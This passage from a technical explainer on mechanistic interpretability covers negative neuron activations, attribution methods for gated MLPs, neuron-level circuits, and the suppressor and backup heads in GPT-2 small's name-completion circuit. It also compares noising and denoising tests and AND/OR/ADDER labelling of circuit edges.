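A negative activation of this neuron always promotes "again", but it can have either of two nearly opposite causes. Telling them apart requires looking at the gate value and the linear input separately, because their product is negative in both cases.

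### Removing and reversing negative gate values

The "again" neuron shows that negative gate values can have an effect, but not how much a model depends on them. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested that dependence in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* by changing what neurons do when their gate value is below zero.

They focused on a small group called **Wasserstein neurons**. To find them, they ran a model on Wikipedia text, collected each neuron's pre-activations (gate values in a gated model), and rescaled them to mean 0 and variance 1. They then computed the Wasserstein distance between each neuron's distribution and a bell curve. This distance is the average amount the values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The neurons with the largest distances also tend to give very different values to nearly identical inputs.

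One such neuron in Pythia 1.4B, an ungated model with GELU neurons, separates "for" from "the". Kong and colleagues examined the ten token pairs that this neuron separated most relative to their input similarity. In eight of them, both pre-activations were negative. If the two values were −0.5 and −3, for example, GELU would turn them into −0.15 and −0.004, preserving a difference that later units can use, whereas ReLU would turn both into zero.

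In the main experiment, the researchers set negative gate values to zero for the 1% of neurons in each layer with the largest Wasserstein distance and left positive values unchanged. As one control, they did the same to a random 1%. As another, they started with the neurons with the smallest distances and added more until the model's perplexity matched that of the main experiment. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model's predictions are, and a value of 10 is like choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Matching the main experiment's perplexity took 40% of the neurons in Llama, 50% in Mistral and 20% in Qwen.

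The table shows accuracy on Targeted Syntactic Evaluation, a set of about 350,000 sentence pairs in which the model should give the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Unchanged | Wasserstein neurons, top 1% | Matched control | Random 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4% | 55.2% | 85.9% | 84.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 84.6% | 54.6% | 87.2% | 84.5% |
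| Qwen3 8B | 84.8% | 78.6% | 82.4% | 84.7% |

Two of the three models fell almost to chance accuracy. On BLiMP, a broader grammar test, the drops were much smaller, between 1.9 and 5.4 points. In Llama, the additional errors were mostly on determiners, punctuation, auxiliary verbs and particles, and the early layers were the most sensitive.

Kong and colleagues argue that these negative values matter for grammar in particular. On eight tests of knowledge and reasoning, altering the Wasserstein neurons raised Llama's error rate by about 4 points on average, compared with about 11 for the matched control. On grammar, altering the Wasserstein neurons did more damage than the control. The results for Mistral were similar. The evidence is weaker in Qwen, where altering the Wasserstein neurons did more damage than the control on four of the eight tests as well as on grammar.

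Another experiment compared four changes to the activation function. The table lists the gate's output at two gate values and the effect of applying each change to Wasserstein neurons.

| Change | Output at −1 | Output at 3 | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.27 | 2.86 | |
| Set the negative side to zero | 0 | 2.86 | Perplexity doubled in Llama and Mistral with 2% of neurons changed |
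| Use ReLU on the positive side | −0.27 | 3 | Very little |
| Set the positive side to zero | −0.27 | 0 | More damage than zeroing the negative side |
| Flip the sign of negative outputs | 0.27 | 2.86 | Perplexity rose from 6.50 to 2,277 with 2% of neurons changed |

Flipping the sign of the negative outputs did more damage than removing them, and when applied to 2% of neurons, it did more damage than removing the positive outputs. Removing the negative outputs loses some information, but flipping them makes each affected neuron push the residual stream in the opposite direction from the one later layers were trained on.

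Kong and colleagues conclude that the sign itself matters, since flipping preserves the size of each output. But flipping also changes each output twice as much as zeroing does, from −0.27 to 0.27 instead of to 0, so we should expect some extra damage. Zeroing doubles the perplexity, which adds about 0.7 to the average loss per token, while flipping raises it to 2,277, which adds about 5.9. Doubling the change in output probably does not explain a loss increase more than eight times as large, although loss need not grow in proportion to that change.

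The researchers are more cautious about whether grammar depends on separating two inputs by different negative values. In Llama, setting negative gate values to zero did more damage to grammar in layers that separated inputs this way more often. But the method removes exactly this separation, so it may itself produce part of the correlation.

### One neuron, two descriptions

Software that labels neurons automatically needs to handle both positive and negative activations. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) reports a neuron that reaches +2.76 on text about polarity and −4.53 on text about deferral in time. If a researcher collects only the highest activations, the label will be "polarity". Ranking by absolute value would put the texts about deferral first and might leave polarity out. The label "polarity or deferral" would still omit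 that the neuron writes in opposite directions in the two cases.

The quote-type channel needed only one description because its two signs represented two values of the same property. Polarity and deferral are not obviously opposites, so this neuron needs a description for each sign.

To generate such pairs of descriptions, Avrahamy and colleagues first split a neuron's weights into concepts without using any text. They rotate the weights slightly, looking for nearby directions that strongly favour or disfavour a small set of tokens, and treat each direction as one of the concepts the neuron combines. A language model then describes each concept from its top tokens and the texts that activate it most. The researchers sort the concepts in w_in by sign and combine each group with all the concepts in w_gate, because w_gate controls whether the neuron fires and w_in controls the sign. A language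 model turns the two lists of concept descriptions into two descriptions of the neuron.

The new descriptions were tested on 150 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A second language model saw a text that activated a neuron and chose which of two descriptions better explained the activation. On texts ranked from 100th to 500th by activation, the new descriptions won 63% to 69% of comparisons against those from a strong method based on top-activating texts. On the highest-ranked texts, they nearly tied with descriptions from another method, which used both top-activating texts and the tokens closest to the neuron's weights. These comparisons do not isolate the benefit of separating positive from negative activations, because the methods also use different evidence.

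The same problem arises for the dictionaries of features that sparse autoencoders learn. In most of them a feature's activation is zero or positive, so representing contrasting concepts such as male and female takes two features with opposite directions. *AbsTopK* (2025) proposes keeping the features with the largest absolute values. Suppose four features have values of 3, −5, 1 and −0.5 and the autoencoder may keep two. The usual rule keeps 3 and 1 and discards −5, the strongest signal, while AbsTopK keeps −5 and 3. According to the paper, this improves reconstruction in four language models and lets a single feature represent two contrasting concepts.

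Signed features halve the number of dictionary entries when the two ends of each feature are related, but they help less when two unrelated concepts share an axis. *Toy Models of Superposition* found that small networks often store pairs of unrelated features in exactly opposite directions, which limits the interference between them. A non-negative dictionary would keep the two features separate, but a signed dictionary could merge them into one entry, which would then need two descriptions, like the neuron for polarity and deferral.

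### Sharing credit between the gate and the linear input

The activation is zero if either the gate or the linear input is zero, so the neuron needs both. Often both detect the same thing, which Gerstner and Schütze call "double checking". In these neurons, w_gate and w_in are nearly at right angles to each other, yet both are fairly similar to the direction of the same concept. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but both have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with (1, 1). A neuron that reads both directions is strongly positive only when both inputs are well above zero, which makes it more selective than a neuron that reads one direction twice.

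This gives attribution methods the same difficulty as the logical AND. If s is the gate's output after SiLU and u is the linear input, the neuron's activation is h = s × u. The slope of h with respect to s is u, so gradient times input gives s a score of s × u. It gives u the same score, so the two scores add up to 2h. For example, if the gate value is 3 before SiLU and the linear input is −2, the activation is −5.72, but s and u each get a score of −5.72.

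RelP's half rule divides both scores by two, so each factor gets −2.86 and the scores again satisfy additive completeness. With a baseline of zero, −2.86 is also each factor's Shapley value for the product. The correction matters more in a deep network than in one neuron, because double counting in each gated layer would otherwise multiply along the path from the output back to the input.

RelP also changes how credit passes through SiLU. It writes the function as the gate value times σ, where σ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the gate value, and treats σ as a constant for the current input. The effect is largest for negative gate values. At a gate value of −2, SiLU outputs −0.24 and its slope is −0.09. Ordinary gradient times input therefore gives the gate value a score of −2 × −0.09 = +0.18, which has the wrong sign. Holding σ at 0.12 gives −2 × 0.12 = −0.24, which is the actual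 output. A method that uses the ordinary slope can thus give the wrong sign to the contributions that Kong and colleagues found important.

Even a corrected score does not show what each factor did. In the example with a gate value of 3 and a linear input of −2, the gate receives a score of −2.86, although it only let the signal through and the negative sign came entirely from the linear input.

An alternative is to credit pairs of features, as *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) does for attention scores. A score is the dot product of a query and a key, each of which is a sum of contributions from features at its own token. Multiplying out the two sums gives one term for each pair of a query feature and a key feature.

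Suppose the query and the key are each a single number. Two features contribute 2 and −1 to the query, and two others contribute 3 and 1 to the key. The score is (2 − 1) × (3 + 1) = 4.

| | Key feature contributing 3 | Key feature contributing 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Query feature contributing 2** | 6 | 2 |
| **Query feature contributing −1** | −3 | −1 |

The four terms add up to 4 without any rule for dividing credit. The half rule would also give a total of 4, with scores of 4 and −2 for the query features and 1.5 and 0.5 for the key features. But those scores would not show which pair produces the largest term, 6, or that a different query feature cancels half of it.

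The same expansion works for a gated neuron if σ is held constant. It has one term for each pairing of a feature read by the gate with a feature read by the linear input. The drawback is that a hundred active features on each side produce 10,000 terms per neuron, and a circuit may contain hundreds of neurons.

### Circuits made of signed neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, applied RelP to individual gated neurons to test a common belief that neurons are too entangled to make small circuits. Their main task was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model should, for example, prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". They scored each unit by attribution, kept the highest-scoring ones and set the rest to their average activations. They then set only the circuit's units to their averages to check whether this destroyed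 the behaviour. A circuit that passes this second test has circuit completeness, which is unrelated to the additive completeness of attribution scores.

Some earlier work used MLP outputs, the numbers that a layer adds to the residual stream, as the units of a circuit. Arora and colleagues used MLP activations, the values of h before multiplication by w_out. With integrated gradients as the attribution method in both cases, circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of outputs.

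Cancellation is a plausible explanation. Each number in an MLP output is a sum of positive and negative contributions from thousands of neurons, and each neuron contributes to thousands of these numbers. Keeping one neuron's effect therefore means keeping many outputs, along with whatever other neurons added to them. Arora and colleagues attribute the difference to the activation function, which acts on each neuron separately and so encourages single neurons to hold meaningful quantities, while nothing similar favors individual numbers in the output.

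Replacing integrated gradients with RelP made the circuits even smaller. About 200 neurons, counted separately at each token position, nearly matched the full model's behaviour on the task, and setting them to their average values nearly eliminated that behaviour. The circuits were as small as those made from sparse autoencoder features, but they didn't require training an autoencoder and avoided the errors it introduces. RelP also needed only one backward pass, while the researchers' version of integrated gradients used ten.

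To draw connections between neurons, the researchers had to correct for the arbitrary signs. Suppose a neuron has an activation of −5 and its attribution to the correct answer is +3, because its w_out points away from that answer. An earlier neuron contributes −4 to this activation. Labelled "−4", the connection would look inhibitory, but it makes the activation more negative and so helps the correct answer. Arora and colleagues divide the contribution by the receiving neuron's activation and multiply by its attribution:

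(−4 ÷ −5) × 3 = +2.4

The result measures how much of the answer's score passes through the connection, and it would be the same if training had given the receiving neuron the opposite signs.

Both signs matter in the circuit the researchers traced for a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with informative descriptions and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Of these 23, 13 act through their negative activations, so a search restricted to positive activations would have missed more than half. The highest-scoring neuron in the "say a capital" group is one of the 13. When the researchers rescaled its activation across 50 such questions, they could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

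A high score in such a circuit does not mean the model needs the neuron. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) examines six neurons involved in the use of "an" before vowels. The researchers removed nearly all other MLP neurons in the same six layers, then tried all 64 combinations of the six. They used KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions agree, to measure how far each combination's predictions were from the original model's.

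| Neurons kept | Distance from the original predictions |
|---|---|
| None of the six | 4.56 |
| One neuron in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| The same neuron and one in layer 5 | 0.07 |
| All six | 0.06 |

The neuron in layer 14 restores most of the behaviour by itself. Yet removing it while keeping the other five barely changes the predictions, because several of them can make up for its absence. As with the logical OR, how important the neuron looks depends on whether it is added alone or removed alone.

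## Suppressors, backups and logic gates in GPT-2's name-completion circuit

Attention heads can also take over one another's work. The best-studied example is in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced this behaviour to 26 of the 144 heads. Two of the 26 lower the score of the right answer, and eight have little effect until someone removes the heads that normally raise that score. Both kinds make it hard to tell how much any one head contributes.

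### Finding the name that appears once

Researchers call the task indirect object identification because Mary, who receives the drink, is the sentence's indirect object. A simple way to solve it is to list the names so far, discard any that appears twice and output the one that is left.

Wang and colleagues built test sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They scored the model by its logits, the numbers it gives to all tokens before converting them into probabilities. The logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for the same model, probably because there the right name must also have a higher logit than every other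 token.

To find the heads responsible, the researchers replaced each head's output with its output on a sentence with three different names. They let each change reach only one target at a time, starting with the final logits and working backwards. In the table, layers and heads are numbered from 0, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
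| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name repeats |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Send the same signal by another route, with the help of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last word, turn the name movers' attention away from "John" (the S stands for subject) |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
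| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Raise the logit of "Mary" when the name movers are missing |

The S-inhibition heads discard the repeated name, "John", by sending the name movers two signals, one for the position of the first "John" and one for the name itself. Wang and colleagues separated the two signals by replacing the heads' outputs with those from altered sentences, and measured the logit difference after each replacement.

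| Name signal | Position signal as in the original | Position signal inverted |
|---|---|---|
| As in the original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| From a random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The effects of the two signals are nearly additive. If each signal counts as +1 when original and −1 when inverted, and a random name counts as 0, then 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name approximates every entry. With both signals inverted, the model's output favors "John" almost as strongly as it originally favored "Mary".

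The rule of discarding repeated names also predicts that the model will make errors when both names repeat. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before John hands over the drink. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability in 23.4% of cases, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence was about John. This is decent evidence for the mechanism, though they concede that someone could have found the examples without knowing the mechanism.

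### Heads that lower the right answer

The two negative name movers work against the right answer, which is odd for heads in a trained model. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads keep the model from being too confident, since training penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied what head 10.7 does on ordinary web text. In one of their examples, "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again because words that have appeared once often reappear. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. McDougall and colleagues call this **copy suppression**. In the sentence about the drink, the name movers' prediction of "Mary" triggers the same mechanism, but here the copied word is correct, so a researcher who studied only the name task would conclude that the head makes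 the model worse.

The weights support this account. For 84.7% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most. The researchers then removed everything the head does except copy suppression, keeping only its downward push on the tokens it attends to, and only for the 5% of tokens in the context that the model was predicting most strongly. This reduced version of the head reproduced 76.9% of the full head's effect on the model's predictions. The account doesn't explain exactly when the head suppresses a word or how strongly.

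Removing the head's direct effect on the output also turns GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. This fits the idea that the head hedges, but McDougall and colleagues point out that the shift could be a side effect of suppressing naive copying.

Negative heads also distort the usual test of a circuit. A circuit is **faithful** if it performs the task about as well as the full model when everything outside it is frozen at average values. Suppose the helpful heads in a model add 6 to the logit difference and the negative heads subtract 3. A circuit with half of the helpful heads and none of the negative ones scores 3, the same as the full model. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls this an unsolved problem. Comparing whole predictions by KL divergence detects deviations in both directions, but it also picks up variation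 unrelated to the task.

The full 26-head name circuit reaches 87% of the model's logit difference of 3.56, a gap of 0.46. A smaller circuit that leaves out the negative heads, the backup heads and a few minor ones does better on this measure, coming within 0.1 of the model, although it is less complete.

### Backups and self-repair

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. The eight backup heads now supplied most of the answer, and the negative heads subtracted less. One negative head, 10.7, even began to raise the right name's logit.

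McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of this compensation to the two negative heads. Copy suppression explains this, because these heads have less to suppress once the name movers stop predicting "Mary". When the name movers predict a name, a negative head attends to it more and a backup head attends to it less. Negative heads lower the score of the name they attend to and backup heads raise it, so when the name movers are removed, both changes in attention raise the score of "Mary".

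In a simplified version, let *a* be 1 when the name movers are working and *b* be 1 when the sentence calls for a name. The backup heads compute *b*(1 − *a*), a veto of the backups by the name movers. The output is then

*a* + *b*(1 − *a*) = *a* + *b* − *ab*

which is the logical OR. So an OR between two groups of heads can consist of a plain sum and a veto, and the inhibition is what makes the second group look idle.

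Researchers call this compensation **self-repair**. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found it in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact. They replaced the output of one layer at a time. When they did this to attention layers in the middle of the network, later layers compensated for about 70% of the resulting drop in the top token's logit. Part of the compensation came from a later attention layer that contributed more to the logit, and part came from MLP layers that lowered it less than before.

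Self-repair doesn't require dropout, because the Chinchilla model shows it and was trained without dropout. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout causes self-repair, because zeroing random activations trains a model to work with parts missing.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the study of self-repair from whole layers to single heads, and from narrow tasks to general text. They compared a head's direct effect, the amount it directly adds to the right token's logit, with the change in that logit when they replaced the head's output. If a head adds 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, later parts of the model have repaired 0.3. Heads in the later layers of several model families showed such repair, but it varied too much from token to token for a single percentage to describe it. Sometimes the repair exceeded the loss, so removing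 a helpful head improved the prediction.

Rescaling accounts for part of the repair, without any help from backup heads. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size. Removing a head whose output points in broadly the same direction as the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by less and scales up everything that remains. Suppose the right token's logit is 15, the head supplies 0.5 of it, and the divisor shrinks enough to scale everything up by 2%. The new logit is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, a fall of 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, but they treat the figure as a rough guide.

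A few neurons in the last MLP layer did much of the remaining repair, mostly by subtracting less than they had before. Which neurons did this varied from token to token. For one head in Pythia-160M, no single neuron was among the ten that contributed most to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens where repair was strongest.

Rushing and Nanda also doubt that "backup" is the right word for the eight heads, since these heads copy names on ordinary text too. When the researchers gave them the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads began to move names. Perhaps the stream holds a draft answer and each layer adds whatever is still missing, so when one head is removed, a later head supplies what it would have added. The evidence is mixed, because the model doesn't seem to compensate in this way for the loss of previous-token and induction heads.

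*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream in intact models. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer in the first two-thirds of the network tended to partly cancel the previous layer's contribution. The cosine similarity between the two contributions averaged about −0.2 and reached −0.4. This pattern emerged during pretraining, and the strength of a layer's correction rose and fell with the contribution it was correcting. If the correction depends on that contribution, removing a layer also removes the next layer's correction, and some of what looks like repair is only the loss of that correction. This can't explain the name circuit, though, because GPT-2 lacks the pattern.

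The suppression of repeated names seems to extend beyond GPT-2. In *Every Component is a Lookup*, Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026) trace positive and negative credit from the answer back to each word in a single run, without removing any part of the model. In Pythia models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the first mention of the repeated name kept its credit, while the second largely lost it. This did not happen in control sentences with three different names. This suggests that larger models also detect the repetition, but it does not establish that they use the same kinds of heads to do so.

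### Noising and denoising

Testing a head by removing it can give a different answer from testing it by restoring it. Both tests need two prompts, an original that produces the behaviour and an altered one that does not. For the name task, the altered prompt might replace the second "John" with "Alice".

In **noising**, the researcher runs the model on the original prompt but replaces one internal value with its value from the altered prompt. If the behaviour breaks, the part of the model that produced that value was necessary. **Denoising** swaps the two prompts, so the researcher runs the altered prompt with one value from the original, and the part was sufficient if the behaviour returns.

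Noising and denoising apply the removal and adding tests from the comparison of attribution scores inside a network, and they fail on the same functions. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with a component C that depends on two inputs, A and B. Both inputs are 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one. If C is A AND B, noising either input switches C off, so noising finds both. Denoising finds neither, because restoring one input leaves the other at 0 and C stays off. If C is A OR B, noising finds neither, because the other input is still 1 and keeps C on. Denoising either input switches C on, so denoising finds both. If C is the sum of A and B, both tests find both inputs.

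The effect of denoising a component also depends on its position in the network. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that receives both words raises the logit of "Prize". Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both words are necessary. Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because its original value already reflects everything before it. Denoising the head alone does not, because "Peace" is still missing.

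### Sorting connections into AND, OR and ADDER gates

Most automatic searches for circuits use noising, so they should tend to miss ORs. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, turned this observation into a scheme for labelling every connection in a circuit. They treat heads and MLP layers as nodes and the connections between them as edges. Each edge runs from a sender to a receiver, and the senders A₁, A₂ and so on can combine in three ways:

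- In an AND gate, the receiver is active only if all of the senders are.
- In an OR gate, it is active if at least one sender is.
- In an ADDER gate, it receives the sum of the senders, each of which has its own effect.

Their first corollary extends Heimersheim and Nanda's result to edges. Noising and denoising both recover every edge of the ADDER gates, but only noising recovers every edge of the AND gates, and only denoising recovers every edge of the OR gates.

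The second concerns the smallest circuit that passes each of two tests, faithfulness and circuit completeness. Circuit completeness requires that removing the circuit destroys the behaviour. Wang and colleagues had set a harder standard, requiring the circuit and the model to behave alike whichever of the circuit's parts are removed from both. Their own circuit failed this standard. A search found a set of heads whose removal left the circuit and the model 3.09 apart in logit difference, nearly as much as the whole original logit difference.

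Suppose B₁ = A₁ AND A₂, B₂ = A₃ OR A₄, and the output is B₁ + B₂. A faithful circuit needs both inputs of the AND but only one of the OR, since either A₃ or A₄ keeps B₂ on. A complete circuit needs only one input of the AND, since removing A₁ alone turns B₁ off, but it needs both A₃ and A₄, since either one left in the model would keep B₂ on. In general, the smallest faithful circuit has all AND and ADDER edges and one edge from each OR gate, and the smallest complete circuit has all OR and ADDER edges and one edge from each AND gate.

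The set rule for labelling edges follows from the first corollary. It compares the edges found by two searches, one with noising and one with denoising. Edges found only by noising belong to AND gates, edges found only by denoising belong to OR gates, and edges found by both belong to ADDER gates. In effect, the rule identifies the sign of the interaction term between the senders.

Chen and colleagues applied this to GPT-2 small with three kinds of search, which miss different parts of an OR when they use noising:

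1. Greedy search, represented by a method called ACDC, tests edges one at a time and permanently drops any that seem not to matter. It drops the first edge of an OR because the second still works. The second then becomes necessary, so the search keeps it. Which edge survives depends on the order.
2. Linear estimation, represented by edge attribution patching (EAP), uses gradients to estimate every edge's effect while all other edges stay in place. It finds neither edge.
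3. A learned mask, represented by Edge Pruning, gives each edge an adjustable weight and looks for a small set that preserves the output. It keeps one edge, depending on the mask's starting values.

With denoising, the same three patterns appear for ANDs.

The researchers tested all three on the name task, on completing a date range with a later year, and on matching "themselves" or "herself" to a subject, comparing circuits of 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 edges in each case. Removing a circuit found by noising and denoising together hurt performance more than removing one of the same size found by noising alone. The gap was largest for linear estimation, as expected from the analysis.

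To test the labels, they removed either one or two edges into the same receiver, 30 times per receiver, on the name task. For AND gates, removing two edges did about as much damage as removing one. Removing a single OR edge changed little. For ADDER gates, removing two edges did clearly more damage than removing one. The test is only partly independent of the labels, because an edge is labelled OR precisely when noising it alone has little effect. Comparing one removal with two is more informative than looking at single removals alone.

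They also checked whether the circuits were more stable. For each setting, they extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds, compared them in pairs, and counted the edges found in only one circuit of a pair. The table shows how much the average count fell on the name task when the search used both tests. The percentages are shares of the maximum possible count, which occurs when two circuits have no edges in common.

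| Search | 100 edges | 5,000 edges |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 3.4 edges (1.7%) | 127 edges (1.3%) |
| Linear estimation | 0.6 edges (0.3%) | 14.5 edges (0.1%) |
| Learned mask | 8.4 edges (4.2%) | 509.5 edges (5.1%) |

The improvement is consistent and mostly small. In absolute numbers it grows with circuit size, which Chen and colleagues stress, but as a share it stays roughly level or falls for two of the three methods.

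Their most interesting finding is that the type of gate was related to the roles Wang and colleagues had given the heads. Edges into an AND gate usually came from heads with different roles. An induction head, for example, needed input from both duplicate-token and previous-token heads. Edges into an OR gate nearly always came from heads with the same role, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. ADDER gates often combined early and late layers, and the final output added up the contributions of the three name movers. Because the roles come from an earlier study that used other methods, this agreement supports the gate labels better than the removal test does. However, the evidence covers only one task and one search method.

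The ADDER label for the name movers is consistent with the earlier result that removing all three causes only a 5% drop, because the two experiments cut different edges. Cutting the edge from a name mover to the output leaves its edges to the backup heads intact, so the backups still receive the signal that suppresses them. Removing the whole head cuts both kinds of edge, so that signal is lost too.

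### What the gates leave out

None of the three gates has an inhibitory input, although negative heads and S-inhibition heads are central to this circuit. If a receiver computes *a*(1 − *b*), so that *b* suppresses *a*, the set rule still labels its edges, but the labels depend on which prompts the researcher chose.

| Original prompt | Altered prompt | Label for the edge from *a* | Label for the edge from *b* |
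|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 1, *b* = 0 | *a* = 0, *b* = 1 | AND | AND |
| *a* = 1, *b* = 1 | *a* = 0, *b* = 0 | OR | AND |
| *a* = 1, *b* = 0 | *a* = 0, *b* = 0 | ADDER | Not found |

In the second row, noising *a* changes nothing because *b* already keeps the receiver off. Denoising *a* switches the receiver on. Under the rule, the edge from *a* therefore counts as an OR edge, even though nothing can substitute for *a*. The simplified backup head has this structure, with the name movers as the veto. Chen and colleagues found that backup heads receive OR edges from several S-inhibition heads, and took this to mean that these heads are interchangeable. They may be, but a veto would produce the same label even if they weren't.

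The labels also depend on which prompt counts as the original. Swapping the two prompts swaps noising and denoising, so every AND edge becomes an OR edge and vice versa. The name task has a natural original because only one of its prompts repeats a name, but the choice between "themselves" and "herself" has none. If a model predicts "themselves" only when two signals are both present, losing either signal is enough to make it predict "herself".

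Real components aren't all-or-nothing either, so the result depends on the threshold for counting an effect. The earlier unit ReLU(2*a* + 2*b* − 1) outputs 3 with both inputs on and 1 with either one alone. Noising one input changes the output by 2, and denoising one changes it by 1. With a threshold of 0.5, both tests detect the edges and the rule classifies the unit as an ADDER. With a threshold of 1.5, only noising detects them and the rule classifies it as an AND. No threshold makes it an OR, even though either input alone turns it on.

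Chen and colleagues examine a related problem they call misalignment. If the denoising search returns fewer edges than the noising search, its list misses some ADDER edges, and the rule labels them AND. If the denoising search returns more, the rule labels some ADDER edges OR. They kept the noising circuit at 100 edges and varied the denoising circuit from 60 to 140. The labels were most consistent when the two circuits were about the same size, so they assumed equal sizes throughout.

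Under that assumption, if two circuits of 100 edges share 60, the 40 edges unique to each give 40 AND edges and 40 OR edges. The two counts must match whenever the circuits are the same size, whatever the model is like. Chen and colleagues report nearly equal numbers of AND and OR edges for greedy search, but they explain this by the way the search selects edges and do not discuss the effect of circuit size. To the extent that the two circuits were the same size, that alone explains the match.

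The extra edges also didn't make the circuits clearly more faithful. Circuits found with both tests matched the model about as well as circuits found with noising alone, except with linear estimation, where noising alone did much worse. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their contribution as mainly theoretical. Their second corollary gives a reason to expect this result, since one edge per OR gate is already enough for faithfulness. As expected, the extra edges do help when someone tries to disable a behaviour.

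### Backups that neither test finds

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that the trouble comes from a common definition of causation, in which one thing causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Philosophers have long known of two kinds of cases where this definition fails.

In overdetermination, several causes are each enough for the effect, as when both inputs to an OR gate are on. A related case is preemption, where one cause acts first and keeps a second from acting. The second would have produced the effect if the first had failed, so removing the first doesn't change the effect, and the first seems not to be a cause. The name movers preempt the backup heads in this way.

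Preemption is harder to detect than an ordinary OR. In the simplified version with perfect backups, the name movers contribute 1 and the backups 0 on the original prompt, and both contribute 0 on the altered one. Denoising the name movers restores the answer, which reveals their role. Denoising or noising the backups only replaces 0 with 0, so neither test detects them. The claim that denoising recovers a whole OR therefore holds only if all of its inputs are active on the original prompt. Denoising the signals that enter the backup heads could still reveal them.

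The backup heads in GPT-2 are somewhat active even when the main heads are intact, and they usually restore only part of a removed head's effect. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that if backups restore 70% of the effect, the remaining 30% is often large enough to notice. Rushing and Nanda add that a search only has to determine whether a head belongs in the circuit, and a few heads usually matter far more than the rest. Heads near the cut-off may still be misclassified.

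The sure way to find a preempted cause is to remove several parts together. Wang and colleagues discovered the backups by removing three name movers at once. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 sets of three, so they could do this only because they already knew which three to remove.

Mueller's other case, which *Skill Path* (2024) retells, concerns chains of causes. A hiker sees a boulder rolling towards them, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking caused the hiker to survive, but the boulder did not cause the survival, because the hiker would have survived without it. The boulder's two effects, endangering the hiker and prompting the escape, cancel out.

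Many searches, including the one that found the name circuit, work backwards from the output one link at a time. Such a search can correctly show that one head affects a second and that the second affects the answer, but it doesn't follow that the first affects the answer. When it doesn't, a search that tests only the first head's effect on the answer would miss a real mechanism.

Stronger guarantees are possible in principle. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses neural network verification, which proves that a property holds for every input in a continuous range instead of testing a sample. Its method certifies that a circuit stays robust across such a range of inputs and across a range of replacement values for the parts outside the circuit. It also offers several guarantees that the circuit has no unnecessary parts. The certificate doesn't cover inputs outside the chosen range,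 so the method would miss a veto that only those inputs trigger.

The guarantees depend on circuit monotonicity, which means that adding parts to a circuit that matches the model well never spoils the match. If this holds, a search can discard parts one by one with a clear stopping point. Negative heads make monotonicity hard to assume for faithfulness as Wang and colleagues measured it. The gap between the circuit and the model was 0.1 for the smaller name circuit and 0.46 for the full one.

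## An active neuron with no net effect: cancellation between paths

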